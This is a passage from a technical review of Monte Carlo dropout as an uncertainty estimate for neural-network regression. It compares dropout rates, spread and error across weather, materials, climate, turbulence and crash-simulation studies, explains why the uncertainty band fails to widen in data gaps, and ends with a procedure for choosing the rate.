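In Garg and colleagues' test, the dropout spread for geopotential was 0.40 × 313, or about 125 m²/s². To match the error, the forecast would need a further, independent source of variation with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{313^2-125^2}\approx 287 .$$

The variance across dropout masks equalled 16 per cent of the squared error, leaving 84 per cent unaccounted for. Part of that gap is the noise term, which Garg and colleagues omitted by treating the raw spread as the forecast's whole uncertainty.

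Their Gaussian network, which learned a standard deviation from the same data, gives a rough idea of the size of that term. The learned standard deviation averaged 0.87 × 315, or 274. Adding its square to the squared dropout spread gives a total standard deviation of about 302 and raises the ratio from 0.40 to 0.96. The same calculation gives ratios of 0.99 for temperature at 850 hPa and 1.04 for temperature at two metres. A learned noise term would therefore probably have removed most of the average overconfidence at a dropout rate of 0.1, with no further loss of accuracy.

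But the 274 may not all be noise. A network's predicted standard deviation also includes any errors the network makes regularly on the training data, even if a better model could avoid them. ECMWF's ensemble, which runs a physical model from much more detailed starting conditions, had an error of only 145 at three days. Much of the apparent noise is therefore predictable with better inputs or a better model.

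If the noise is 274, the ensemble mean misses the best possible forecast from these inputs by about 151, and the spread of 125 is 83 per cent of that error, which it should match. If the noise is 145, the mean misses by about 277 and the spread is 45 per cent of the error. The right noise value for the network's coarse inputs probably lies in between, since a 600 km grid omits details that affect the weather three days later. In that case, dropout understated the model uncertainty by a factor of between 1.2 and 2.2, rather than the 2.5 implied by the raw ratio.

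Raising the dropout rate is a poor way to account for noise that the inputs cannot explain. For the sampled networks' predictions to spread enough to match that noise, each network would have to predict less accurately, and their mean would become less accurate too.

A Gaussian at each grid point does not describe how neighbouring points vary together. Garg and colleagues give the example of a flood forecaster, who needs the distribution of total rain over a river basin. Each dropout member is a complete, coherent map, so the forecaster can add up its rain over the basin. Independent noise added at each point would correct the width there but would largely cancel in the total.

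### Dropout added only after training

Scher and Messori (2020), in *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts*, trained a network without dropout, then added dropout after every convolutional layer except the last. The network forecast 500 hPa geopotential over the Northern Hemisphere six hours ahead, and they reached longer lead times by feeding each forecast back in as the next input. They trained on data from 1976 to 2016, tested on data from 2017 and 2018, and drew 100 ensemble members at each of seven dropout rates: 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4.

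At a lead time of 60 hours, a dropout rate of 0.001 gave the lowest error and the lowest CRPS. This was the smallest rate tested, so the true optimum may be lower. As the rate rose, the spread kept growing, while the error grew and then levelled off. The spread could therefore match the error at a high rate, but only because the forecasts were already about as bad as they could get. In that case, a spread-error ratio near 1 is not a reason to choose the high rate.

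The correlation between spread and error was highest at a dropout rate of 0.01, ten times the best rate for accuracy. This correlation measures whether the ensemble members disagree more on the days when the ensemble is more wrong. Doubling every spread would leave the correlation unchanged, so it doesn't show whether the spread has the right size. Scher and Messori found that choosing settings by correlation markedly worsened both the error and the CRPS across their methods.

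A dropout rate of 0.001 was enough to produce a substantial spread. When each method was tuned for the lowest error, the dropout ensemble had about as much spread as an ensemble of 20 separately trained networks. The spread of the separately trained ensemble grew to match its error as it gained members. In a layer of 500 equal weights trained with dropout, a rate of 0.001 would give a spread of about 0.14 per cent of the output.

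The formula for a linear last layer explains part of this sensitivity. The spread grows with the sum of the units' squared contributions, and training without masks does nothing to keep that sum small. Suppose the contributions of 500 units add up to an output of 10. If each unit contributes 0.02, the squares add up to 0.2, and a rate of 0.1 gives a spread of 0.15. If 250 units contribute 1.02 each and the other 250 contribute −0.98 each, the output is still 10, but the squares add up to about 500 and the same rate gives a spread of 7.5.

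With every unit active, both networks make the same prediction, so plain squared error doesn't distinguish between them. Training with masks strongly favours the network with small, even contributions. The fragile network, whose contributions are large and cancel, would need a rate of about 0.00004 to have a spread of only 0.15. Real networks fall between these extremes, but those trained without masks can be much closer to the fragile one.

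In deeper layers, masks can also shift the average prediction. A common type of unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the input is normally 0 and the masks make it vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the unit's output averages 0.4 instead of 0. Drawing more members does not remove this shift. Training with masks adjusts the later layers to the shift, but in a network trained without masks it carries through as an error. In Scher and Messori's forecasts, such errors could build up over the ten steps needed to reach 60 hours.

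They caution that their results may not carry over to more skilful weather networks, because their network's errors did not grow exponentially with lead time, as errors in a chaotic atmosphere should.

Scher and Messori's best rate is a hundredth of Garg and colleagues', but the two studies also used different networks and forecasting schemes. Rock, Azevedo and colleagues (2021) made a cleaner comparison in image classification, in *On Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for Resource-Constrained Mobile Applications*. They trained the same network at rates of 10, 30, 50 and 70 per cent and ran each version at rates from 0 to 90 per cent. They used a form of dropout that removes whole feature maps (the output grids of a convolutional layer), drew three members and tested them on heavily corrupted photographs.

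Networks trained at a low dropout rate lost accuracy quickly as the prediction rate rose. Those trained at a high rate started slightly less accurate but lost accuracy slowly or not at all. Confidence matched actual accuracy considerably better when the prediction rate was 10 to 50 percentage points above the training rate. On the photographs, the best combination was 10 per cent in training and 30 per cent at prediction.

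Rock and colleagues report that this combination equalled or beat three separately trained networks, but their dropout network's layers were three times as wide. In a second task, outlining human bodies in images, the ensemble of separate networks scored 0.889 for overlap with the correct outline, and the dropout network scored 0.855.

Training with masks makes a network more tolerant of them. This should also hold for regression, since it concerns how the network uses its units, but the calibration gain may not carry over. A classifier outputs a probability for each class, and averaging over members that disagree lowers the highest probability directly, which corrects overconfidence. A regression mean includes no measure of confidence, so any benefit has to come from the spread being the right size.

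*Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN, a geometric deep learning tracking pipeline* (2025) describes a similar test in particle physics. The network scores whether two signals in a detector belong to the same particle's track. The team trained it at a dropout rate of 10 per cent, then ran it at rates from 5 to 95 per cent. Below 30 per cent, the uncertainty at a given average score kept the same order of magnitude, and they concluded that the choice of rate does not matter. That conclusion is too strong for anyone who needs an interval, because the spread can change substantially within an order of magnitude. In a linear layer with fixed weights, going from 5 to 30 per cent makes it 2.9 times as wide.

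*Monte Carlo Dropout for Weather Forecasting* (Thorbensen, 2025), a master's thesis at Aalborg University, is a more recent attempt to add dropout to an already trained weather model, but its results are hard to trust. Thorbensen used Aurora, a large Microsoft weather model that was trained without ordinary dropout but with a related method that randomly skips whole blocks of layers. He switched on ordinary dropout at prediction time, at rates of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, in ensembles of three, five or eight members. The forecasts started on the first five days of January 2022.

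| Three members, temperature at 2 m | Rate 0.05 | Rate 0.10 | Rate 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE (K) | 7.39 | 7.90 | 8.30 |
| Spread-error ratio | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

In these figures, spread and error both grow as the rate is raised, which is the usual pattern. With five or eight members, however, the error jumped to about 17.2 K at every rate and the ratio fell below 0.06. A fault in the forecasting or scoring code seems likely, because adding members from the same ensemble should slightly lower the error of the mean. Several rows also agree to every printed digit, although the masks should have differed, and Aurora without dropout had an error of 13.4 K, almost nine times the three-day error of Garg and colleagues' much coarser network.

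The thesis does identify a mismatch between the two kinds of random removal, and recommends skipping blocks at prediction time, as in training. Another weakness of the forecasting procedure was that differences between members could not build up over the forecast, because at each step Thorbensen averaged the members and gave all of them that average as their next input.

### Carbon crystals under strain

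Omitted noise complicates the weather results but has little effect on the experiments in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026). An interatomic potential predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces between them. The targets came from density functional theory, a quantum-mechanical calculation that gives the same answer each time apart from small numerical errors. If the spread is much smaller than the error in these experiments, the members' estimates of the function are therefore too similar.

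The data set contained 4,788 arrangements of carbon atoms in diamond, graphite and graphene. The network had three hidden layers of 128 units, all with dropout, and each ensemble had 100 members. Kurniawan and colleagues used the spread without rescaling it.

At a dropout rate of 0.1, the spread was about the right size on held-out arrangements similar to the training data. On average, it matched or exceeded the mean absolute error. This is a slightly easier standard than a spread-error ratio of 1, since for normally distributed errors the mean absolute error is only 0.8 times the RMSE. The spread was less useful for identifying individual bad predictions, because it generally correlated only weakly with the size of the error.

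They then stretched and compressed each crystal by up to 10 per cent and compared the predicted energies with new quantum-mechanical calculations. About 68 per cent of the correct energies should lie within one spread of the predicted mean, but for diamond most lay outside that range. Diamond's energy should rise as the crystal stretches, but the predicted curve levelled off. The training data included deliberately strained arrangements of single-layer graphene but none of diamond, so the network was extrapolating.

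Raising the dropout rate above 0.1 widened the band, mainly for stretched diamond. The predictions there also became more accurate, because the predicted energy began to rise with stretching, as it should. Kurniawan and colleagues warn that this gain "seems incidental rather than systematic". In compressed diamond, the same increase left both the error and the spread largely unchanged.

At a dropout rate of 80 per cent, the predicted energy was nearly constant and the members hardly varied. About 26 of the 128 units in each hidden layer survive at that rate, and a given path through all three layers survives in fewer than 1 per cent of masks, compared with 73 per cent at a dropout rate of 10 per cent. Kurniawan and colleagues attribute the flat curves to a loss of learning capacity. The spread probably collapsed because the network used its output bias to predict an average energy, as Verdoja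 and Kyrki's small network did when trained to predict a constant.

Results for other properties of carbon were mixed. In graphene and graphite, higher rates reduced overconfidence in the energy near the ends of the strain range, until the predictions failed at a dropout rate of about 80 per cent. The predicted frequencies at which the crystals vibrate fell further below the correct values as the rate rose, and the spread grew too slowly to make up for the larger errors. These frequencies depend on how sharply the energy curves when atoms move. A network that responds less to the atoms' positions flattens that curve, so every member of the ensemble predicts frequencies that are too low.

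Kurniawan and colleagues say in their discussion that a higher dropout rate is effective against overconfidence, but in their conclusion they say that tuning the rate has limited effectiveness. The vibration results support the more cautious statement. Kurniawan and colleagues also found that the spread can shrink as a crystal moves further from the training data, and changing the average width of the spread does not correct this.

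### Climate, physics simulation and sensor calibration

In one climate-modelling study, even a small increase in the dropout rate reduced accuracy. Behrens, Beucler and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Atmospheric Processes in Earth System Models and Quantifying Uncertainties*, trained networks to predict the effects of clouds and turbulence too small for a climate model's grid. From 109 inputs describing a column of air, each network predicted 112 outputs, such as heating rates at different heights. They placed dropout directly before the output layer and drew seven ensemble members. They knew that a rate of 0.01 gave too little spread, but they kept it because 0.05 clearly reduced accuracy.

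The resulting ensemble was the most overconfident of the methods compared. Nearly all the test values fell below the lowest of its seven predictions or above the highest. Seven predictions divide the possible values into eight intervals, and with a reliable ensemble a test value would be equally likely to fall in any of them, so only a quarter would fall in the two outer ones.

Omitted noise explains part of this. The same large-scale weather can produce different clouds, and Behrens and colleagues wanted the spread to represent that randomness, but varying the dropout mask does not measure it. With about 55 million training examples, uncertainty about the average response may also have been small. Yet an ensemble of seven separately trained networks, which also had no noise term, came much closer to the right spread. One of those networks performed very badly on some outputs, though, which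 probably made the ensemble look better calibrated than seven good networks would have.

*Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026) provides the clearest numbers on rate and spread. Neural operators are networks trained to approximate physics simulations, for example by predicting the later state of a fluid from its starting state. The experiment tested four dropout rates and measured the coverage of intervals meant to contain 90 per cent of the true values. The third column below shows the square-root formula's predictions, calculated from the measured spread at a rate of 0.01.

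| Dropout rate | Measured spread | Spread from the formula | Accuracy (%) | Coverage (%), target 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 96.21 | 18.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.012 | 0.014 | 96.55 | 24.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 95.87 | 31.2 |
| 0.20 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 94.12 | 42.8 |

The formula is for a wide layer with a fixed output, but it predicts the growth of the spread in these networks almost exactly. Raising the dropout rate twentyfold made the spread about five times as wide. Error was lowest at a rate of 0.05, at 3.45 per cent, and rose to 5.88 per cent as the rate increased.

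At the highest dropout rate, 0.20, the 90 per cent intervals contained only 42.8 per cent of the true values. If the errors are normal, the intervals would have to be about 2.9 times as wide to reach 90 per cent. By the square-root formula, that requires a dropout rate of about 0.68, even if the errors stop growing at 0.20, and they were already growing quickly. Simulated targets usually have almost no noise, so the missing width is probably model uncertainty. At 0.05, the rate the paper recommends as a good balance between accuracy and uncertainty, the intervals contained only a quarter of the true values.

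*Uncertainty-Aware Online Extrinsic Calibration* (2025) tested dropout rates from 0.05 to 0.5 in a network that estimates the relative position and orientation of sensors on a vehicle. The smallest rate that gave consistent results worked best. Higher rates reduced performance, though less than using too few runs did. The team chose 25 runs and a rate of 0.25 for the main layers. For the final part of the network, they chose 0.05 on one driving data set and 0.10 on another. A sweep that applies a single rate to the whole network would miss such a combination.

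### Rate, spread and error compared

The table lists the regression experiments run at more than one dropout rate. "Both" means the rate applied in training and at prediction time.

| Study | Where the rate applied | Rates | Spread as the rate rose | Error as the rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Messori | Prediction only | 0.001 to 0.4 | Grew throughout | Lowest at 0.001, then grew and levelled off |
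| Garg and colleagues | Both | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | Ratio 0.40 at 0.1 for geopotential, slightly higher above | Lowest at 0.1, much larger above |
| Behrens and colleagues | Both | 0.01, 0.05 | Far too narrow at 0.01 | Clearly larger at 0.05 |
| Thorbensen, three members | Prediction only | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 | Ratio 0.23, 0.33, 0.39 for temperature | 7.4, 7.9, 8.3 K |
| Kurniawan and colleagues | Both | 0.1 to at least 0.8 | Grew for stretched diamond, little change under compression, collapsed at 0.8 | Smaller for stretched diamond, little change under compression, larger for vibrations |
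| *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* | One rate per test | 0.01, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.006, 0.012, 0.019, 0.031 | Smallest at 0.05, larger above |

The spread grew with the dropout rate in almost every case, but slowly. In Thorbensen's three-member forecasts, tripling the rate from 0.05 to 0.15 made the temperature spread 1.9 times as wide, close to the 1.8 given by the square-root formula. Doubling the spread therefore takes about four times the dropout rate, and most of these networks were already losing accuracy at that rate.

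In the experiments that trained with dropout masks and tried several low rates, the error was smallest at a rate of 0.05 for the physics simulations and 0.1 for the weather network. Raising the rate up to that point improves both the spread and the accuracy, while raising it further improves the spread but reduces the accuracy. The turning point varies too much between tasks to take from another study. The climate networks, for example, had already lost accuracy at 0.05.

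When the targets were noisy, the most accurate rate in these sweeps never gave a raw spread as large as the errors. The carbon potential came closest to a match, at a rate of 0.1, but its targets had almost no noise and the match held only for familiar structures. Low noise alone does not ensure a match, since the physics simulations probably had equally clean targets and their intervals were far too narrow. Some later weather models have come close to a calibrated spread using dropout, but with changes to more than the rate.

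Larger networks might move the turning point. Rock and colleagues found that wider layers kept their accuracy at higher rates, and Kurniawan and colleagues suggest designing wider or deeper potentials to achieve this. The benefit for spread is uncertain, because widening a layer also averages out more of the difference between masks.

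## Where changing the rate does not help: gaps in the data and extrapolation

Raising the dropout rate makes the uncertainty band wider, but by much the same factor at every input. A useful band also needs the right shape: narrow where training data are plentiful and wide where they are missing. If dropout acts only on the last hidden layer and the output layer is linear, the formula for the spread separates size from shape:

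$$s(x)=\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\;\times\;\sqrt{\sum_k c_k(x)^2}$$

The dropout rate p appears only in the first factor, which sets the overall width of the band. How the width varies with x depends on the hidden units' contributions c_k(x), which depend on the trained weights. With the weights fixed, raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 triples the spread at every x. If the band is no wider in a gap than beside the data at p = 0.1, the same is true at p = 0.5.

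Retraining at the new dropout rate changes the weights, so it can also change the shape of the uncertainty band. But the training loss measures errors only at the training inputs, and nothing in it favours a wider band elsewhere.

### A function with a gap in its data

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested the shape of the band on a known function, a sine wave plus a random parabola. The inputs ran from −1.3 to 1.3, but the training points lay only between −1 and −0.5 and between 0.5 and 1. This left a gap in the middle and a strip without data at each end. They used 15, 50 or 150 training points and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.2.

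Their dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The dropout rate was 0.15 in both layers. They compared its 95 per cent band with those of two Bayesian models. One was a Gaussian process, under which nearby inputs have similar outputs. The other was a two-hidden-layer neural network whose weights they sampled from the posterior with a long-running algorithm.

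Both Bayesian bands were narrow near the data and widened in the gap and at the ends. The dropout band had nearly the same width across the whole range, at all three sample sizes. Raising the noise to 0.2 widened the dropout band by about as much near the data as in the gap.

The dropout network's accuracy depended heavily on its random starting weights, but the shape of its band changed little. Over 100 starts, the mean squared error averaged 0.384 with a standard deviation of 0.156. In the four runs that Djupskås and colleagues plotted, the mean prediction varied while the band behaved the same way. Pooling networks from different starts did produce a band that widened away from the data.

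In a second experiment, the target was a smooth surface over two inputs, with ripples in the middle, and all the training data came from outside a circle around the ripples. The Gaussian process received 500 points and the dropout network 10,000, which gave them a similar fit to the training data. Inside the circle, the Gaussian process's variance rose, but the dropout variance stayed constant even though the network's errors were large. No method could have learned the ripples from data outside the circle, so the only useful output there was a wide uncertainty band.

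These experiments do not show that every dropout band is flat. Djupskås and colleagues tested one dropout rate on small networks, and they compared the bands in plots without reporting coverage in the gap. The sampled network used tanh units, which level off for large inputs, so some of its difference from the dropout network could come from the units. The Gaussian process is not a neutral standard either, because once its settings are fixed, its variance depends only on where the training inputs lie. Its band therefore widens in any gap, even one where the function is easy to guess. Djupskås and colleagues call for more experiments before anyone rejects the method outright.

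### Why the band cannot peak between two clusters

For one class of networks, a flat or sagging band in the gap is a mathematical necessity. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that the variance s²(x) is a convex function of the input x under these conditions:

- The network is fully connected and has one hidden layer of ReLU units.
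- Dropout acts on the hidden units, independently for each unit, and not on the inputs.

A function is convex if, on the straight line between any two inputs, its graph never rises above the chord joining its two end values. The proof is short:

1. By the formula above, s²(x) is p/(1 − p) times the sum of the c_k(x)². Each c_k(x) is the output h_k(x) of hidden unit k times a fixed weight.
2. Before the ReLU, each unit's value changes along a straight line as x moves in any fixed direction, because dropout leaves the first layer of weights alone.
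3. After the ReLU and squaring, h_k(x)² is zero on one side of some point and a rising parabola on the other. This shape is convex.
4. A sum of convex functions with positive multipliers is convex.

The variance on the line between two clusters of data therefore never exceeds the larger of its two end values, and the same is true of its square root, the spread. If the network's predictions have a small spread at both clusters, they must also have a small spread in the gap. For example, if the spread is 0.1 at one cluster and 0.2 at the other, it is at most 0.2 at every point on the line between them.

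The proof holds for any weights and any dropout rate, so changing the loss, prior or optimiser cannot avoid the bound. A higher rate raises the bound in the gap only by raising the spread at the data as well. Adding a constant noise term does not help either, because a convex function plus a constant is still convex.

Convexity allows the band to widen beyond the outermost data. In a ReLU network it usually does eventually, because the outputs of active units keep growing with distance. But the weights determine how fast the band widens, and the error may grow faster or slower.

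If dropout also acts on the inputs, the variance need not be convex, but other limits apply. With a single input variable, dropout removes that input in a share p of the members, so each of their outputs is the same for every x. From this, Foong and colleagues deduce that the mean predictions at two inputs can differ by at most 2ε√(2/p) if the spread at both is below ε, however deep the network is. At p = 0.1, a mean prediction that changes by 1 between two inputs must have a spread of at least 0.11 at one of them, even with unlimited data at both.

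Exact Bayesian linear regression also has a convex variance, so convexity alone does not make a variance wrong. Foong and colleagues therefore checked what exact inference would give for the same kind of network. They placed two clusters of data in a two-dimensional input space and trained a dropout network of 50 ReLU units at a rate of 0.05. They compared it with a long sampling run on a network of the same design, and with the Gaussian process that such networks approach as they become infinitely wide. The sampling run and the Gaussian process agreed closely, and both gave much higher uncertainty between the clusters than at them. The dropout network's uncertainty was no higher there than at the data. The sampled network also used ReLU units, so a difference in units cannot explain this result.

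### Deeper networks can widen the band but usually do not

The convexity theorem applies only to networks with one hidden layer, so it does not cover the network that Djupskås and colleagues trained. By contrast, Foong and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers, a wide enough dropout network can approximate any continuous mean and any continuous variance as closely as desired on any closed, bounded range of inputs. This result holds for any dropout rate between 0 and 1.

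Their construction uses a pair of units in the second hidden layer that always receive the same value a(x) and have outgoing weights of +1 and −1. When the mask keeps both units or drops both, their contributions sum to zero. When it drops just one, the output moves up or down by a(x). The pair leaves the mean prediction unchanged and adds a variance of about 2p(1 − p)a(x)². The earlier layer can make a(x) nearly zero at the data and large in the gap. The rest of the network spreads the mean prediction over many units, so the masks barely change it.

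Ordinary training did not produce such solutions. Foong and colleagues trained dropout networks with one to ten hidden layers on the two clusters and compared their spread with that of the matching Gaussian process at 300 points along the line between them. The dropout spread was often about ten times too small between the clusters and somewhat too large at the clusters. Adding layers did not fix this. A prior with smaller weights reduced the overconfidence in the gap but increased the already excessive spread at the clusters. Networks with three hidden layers showed similar errors on random pairs of clusters in five dimensions.

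Foong and colleagues also started a network with two hidden layers from weights that already gave a good band, wide in the gap and narrow at the data. As they switched to the usual dropout objective, the extra width in the gap disappeared. They conclude that the objective is at least part of the cause. This fits the construction, because a cancelling pair does not reduce the error at the training inputs but does increase the penalty on large weights.

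The missing uncertainty matters most when a program uses the spread to decide where to collect data. Foong and colleagues tested this on a ship propulsion data set with 14 inputs. Each method started with five labelled examples and added 50 more, one at a time, each time choosing the example with the highest predictive uncertainty. For the Gaussian process that corresponds to one hidden layer, the RMSE was 0.04 with examples chosen this way and 0.12 with random ones. For dropout with one hidden layer, it was 0.69 with chosen examples and 0.22 with random ones. With two to four hidden layers, choosing by uncertainty was about as good as choosing at random. The dropout spread stayed high at clusters that already had many labels, so the program kept choosing examples from them.

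### How average coverage hides the gap

A user who measures coverage over a whole test set can easily miss a prediction band with the wrong shape. Suppose a network predicts the strength of steel parts from their thickness, and its training parts are 1 to 3 mm or 5 to 7 mm thick. Of 1,000 test parts, 950 come from those ranges and 50 are between 3 and 5 mm. The network's errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 unit in the training ranges and 4 units in the gap. The table compares three bands.

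| Band around the prediction | Coverage, familiar thickness (%) | Coverage in the gap (%) | Coverage overall (%) | Average half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±2.28 everywhere | 97.7 | 43 | 95 | 2.28 |
| ±7.84 everywhere | Almost 100 | 95 | 99.8 | 7.84 |
| ±1.96 near data, ±7.84 in the gap | 95 | 95 | 95 | 2.25 |

The constant band of ±2.28 passes a test for 95 per cent coverage but misses more than half of the parts in the gap. If the band is two standard deviations on each side, the overall spread-error ratio of 0.86 suggests only mild overconfidence, but the ratio is 1.14 for familiar parts and 0.29 in the gap.

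To reach 95 per cent coverage in the gap, the band must be 3.4 times as wide. If the whole band comes from dropout, the square-root formula implies that the dropout rate must rise from 0.1 to about 0.57, even if the errors do not grow. The band is then four times too wide for 95 per cent of the parts. A band of the right shape gives 95 per cent coverage in both regions and is slightly narrower on average than the constant band that failed.

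The problem is harder to see when the training and test sets come from a random split of the same data, because few or no test cases then fall in the gap. Materials databases contain many similar entries, and Tan, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* that random splits therefore overestimate performance. They held out whole clusters of similar materials instead.

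Measuring coverage separately for each group can reveal the fault in real data. *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports coverage for molecules grouped by scaffold, the ring structure at their core. On unfamiliar scaffolds, the dropout bands were narrow and systematically contained too few of the true values.

### Turbulence formulas outside the training range

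Fluid simulations cannot resolve the smallest eddies, so engineers use a formula called a turbulence closure to supply their average effect. In *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025) trained networks to reproduce a known closure with two inputs and three outputs. The formula gives exact targets, so an uncertainty band that is too narrow cannot be explained by leaving out noise in the data.

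The closure switches between branches according to the sign of a quantity D. Grogan and colleagues trained each method on the full range of inputs, then only on inputs with D ≥ 0, and then only on those with D ≤ 0. In the last two cases, the test included the side missing from the training data. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 20 units and a dropout rate of p = 0.001.

The table gives the miscalibration area, which is the gap between stated and observed probabilities, averaged over all levels. Zero is perfect and 0.5 is the worst possible. It also gives approximate spread-error ratios, calculated from the published averages. The published formula for the average uncertainty gives a standard deviation, but the reported values fit the published likelihoods only if they are variances, so the ratios use the square roots of those values.

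| Method | Measure | Trained on all inputs | D ≥ 0 only | D ≤ 0 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | Miscalibration area | 0.143 | 0.485 | 0.439 |
| | Spread-error ratio | 2.6 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Deep ensemble, 40 networks | Miscalibration area | 0.096 | 0.138 | 0.116 |
| | Spread-error ratio | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Exact Gaussian process | Miscalibration area | 0.397 | 0.363 | 0.289 |
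| | Spread-error ratio | 16 | 6 | 2.6 |

When the training data covered the full range, the dropout spread was larger than the errors. This agrees with *Quantifying Model Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (Grogan, Dutta and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same closure that called dropout under-confident. When the training data included only D ≥ 0, the dropout error rose about fiftyfold, but the spread rose by a factor of only 1.6. With only D ≤ 0, the error rose about seventyfold and the spread fell by almost half.

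In the D ≥ 0 case, Grogan and colleagues observed that the uncertainty of every method, including dropout, rose outside the training region and followed the trend of the error, but the dropout band widened far too little.

The low dropout rate explains part of this. With 40 hidden units and a rate of 0.001, about 96 per cent of masks leave every hidden unit on, so most members are copies of the same network. A higher rate would have given more spread, but the spread would have to be about 13 times as wide to match the average error in the D ≥ 0 case. By the square-root formula, that takes a rate of about 0.14. This rate would also widen the spread in the familiar region, where the network trained on the full range already had a spread 2.6 times its error.

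### Results more favourable to dropout

Some recent regression studies report that the dropout band widens on unfamiliar inputs. In *Surrogate Modelling of Proton Dose with Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Quantification*, Pim and Pryer (2025) trained a network to replace slow simulations of the radiation dose in proton therapy. They report that the variance across masks grew when the inputs moved away from the training distribution. This growth is a useful warning, but whether it makes the interval wide enough depends on how fast the error grows, as the turbulence results show.

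Tan and colleagues tested 12 network designs on 1,375 tasks, each with a held-out group of unfamiliar materials. They applied dropout at a rate of 0.1 before the output layer and trained the networks with evidential regression, in which a network outputs the parameters of a distribution over both the mean and the noise. Averaging those parameters over 50 masks gave an uncertainty score that correlated with the errors more strongly than the alternatives did in most tasks. Because the score combines dropout with a learned uncertainty, the result does not show that the variance across masks alone tracks the errors. The correlation also does not measure whether the uncertainty band is the right size.

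The most striking result in favour of dropout is in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (Chavare, 2026). The network predicted how a steel bumper beam deforms in a crash, given the thickness of its two parts. Chavare trained it on 85 simulations and tested it on five more. Each layer's dropout rate was learned during training and ended between 0.08 and 0.14. A band of two spreads on either side of the prediction contained the true movement of one point on the beam at all 101 time steps in all five tests. An ensemble of ten separately trained networks had a coverage of 42 per cent. Nine of the ten agreed closely and shared the same error.

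All 90 simulations came from one sampling plan, so the tests involved neither a gap nor extrapolation. Five runs are also a small sample, because the time steps within a run are strongly related. The average band width in each run was between 12.6 and 15.3 mm, and its correlation with the network's error over the whole beam was only 0.03 across the five runs. Within each run the band widened late in the crash, when the predictions tend to drift. But the beam has also moved furthest by then, and dropout spread often grows with the size of the output. A better test of the band's shape would hold out a block of thicknesses and compare the band there with the errors.

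## Choosing a dropout rate and checking the result

Choosing a dropout rate requires testing several rates on held-out data. The forecast needs to include a noise term during these tests. Without one, a high rate can look good only because the extra spread across dropout masks compensates for the missing noise.

### The procedure

1. Split the data into a training set, a validation set for choosing the settings and a test set for the final check. If neighbouring cases resemble one another, as successive days of weather do, split by whole blocks such as years. Keep one region of inputs, such as a range of thicknesses, out of training as well.
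2. Add a noise term. The network can output a noise variance for each input, or the user can fit a single variance to the validation errors.
3. Train the network at several rates, for example 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. Closer spacing gains little, because at low rates even tripling the rate widens the spread by only about 70 per cent. Repeat each training from several random starts, since the starting weights can affect the error as much as the rate does.
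4. At each rate, refit the noise term and record the RMSE, the spread-error ratio, the CRPS, and the coverage and average width of the intervals. Calculate the ratio for the raw spread and again for the total standard deviation.
5. Pick the rate with the lowest CRPS, provided that the coverage is close to the stated level. If two rates score about the same, prefer the one whose spread is larger on the cases with larger errors.
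6. Run the chosen network once on the test set and once on the region kept out of training. If coverage is right on the test set but far too low in the sparse region, a higher rate is no remedy, because it widens the band everywhere.

The table shows steps 4 and 5 applied to an invented task with normal errors. The spread follows the square-root formula, and the fitted noise raises the total standard deviation to the RMSE.

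| Dropout rate | RMSE | Raw spread | Coverage of a 95 per cent interval from the raw spread (%) | Fitted noise (standard deviation) | CRPS, raw spread | CRPS with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 35 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 49 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 1.15 | 0.65 | 73 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 1.80 | 1.22 | 82 | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.02 |

A dropout rate of 0.1 gives the lowest error, but its raw interval misses half the values, which the error alone does not show. Raw coverage is best at 0.6, where the error is nearly twice as high. With the noise term, coverage is 95 per cent at every rate, so it no longer helps to choose between them, but the CRPS is still best at 0.1. The scatter in the data does not depend on the dropout rate, so the rise in the fitted noise to 1.32 means that the noise term includes errors caused by dropout.

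In *Characterizing Monte Carlo Dropout to Quantify Uncertainty in Trained Neural Networks*, Luna, Luna and Figueiredo trained a large network with a dropout rate of 0.5 to predict median house values in California. They then ran it with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.9, without a noise term. The error was lowest at rates of 0.4 to 0.6, around the training rate. Above that range, coverage kept rising towards 100 per cent, but the error rose above that of a single pass without dropout.

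For one area with a true value of $500,000, the 95 per cent interval ran from $153,000 to $267,000 at a dropout rate of 0.1. At 0.7 it ran from about $67,000 to $567,000, which includes the true value but is about $500,000 wide.

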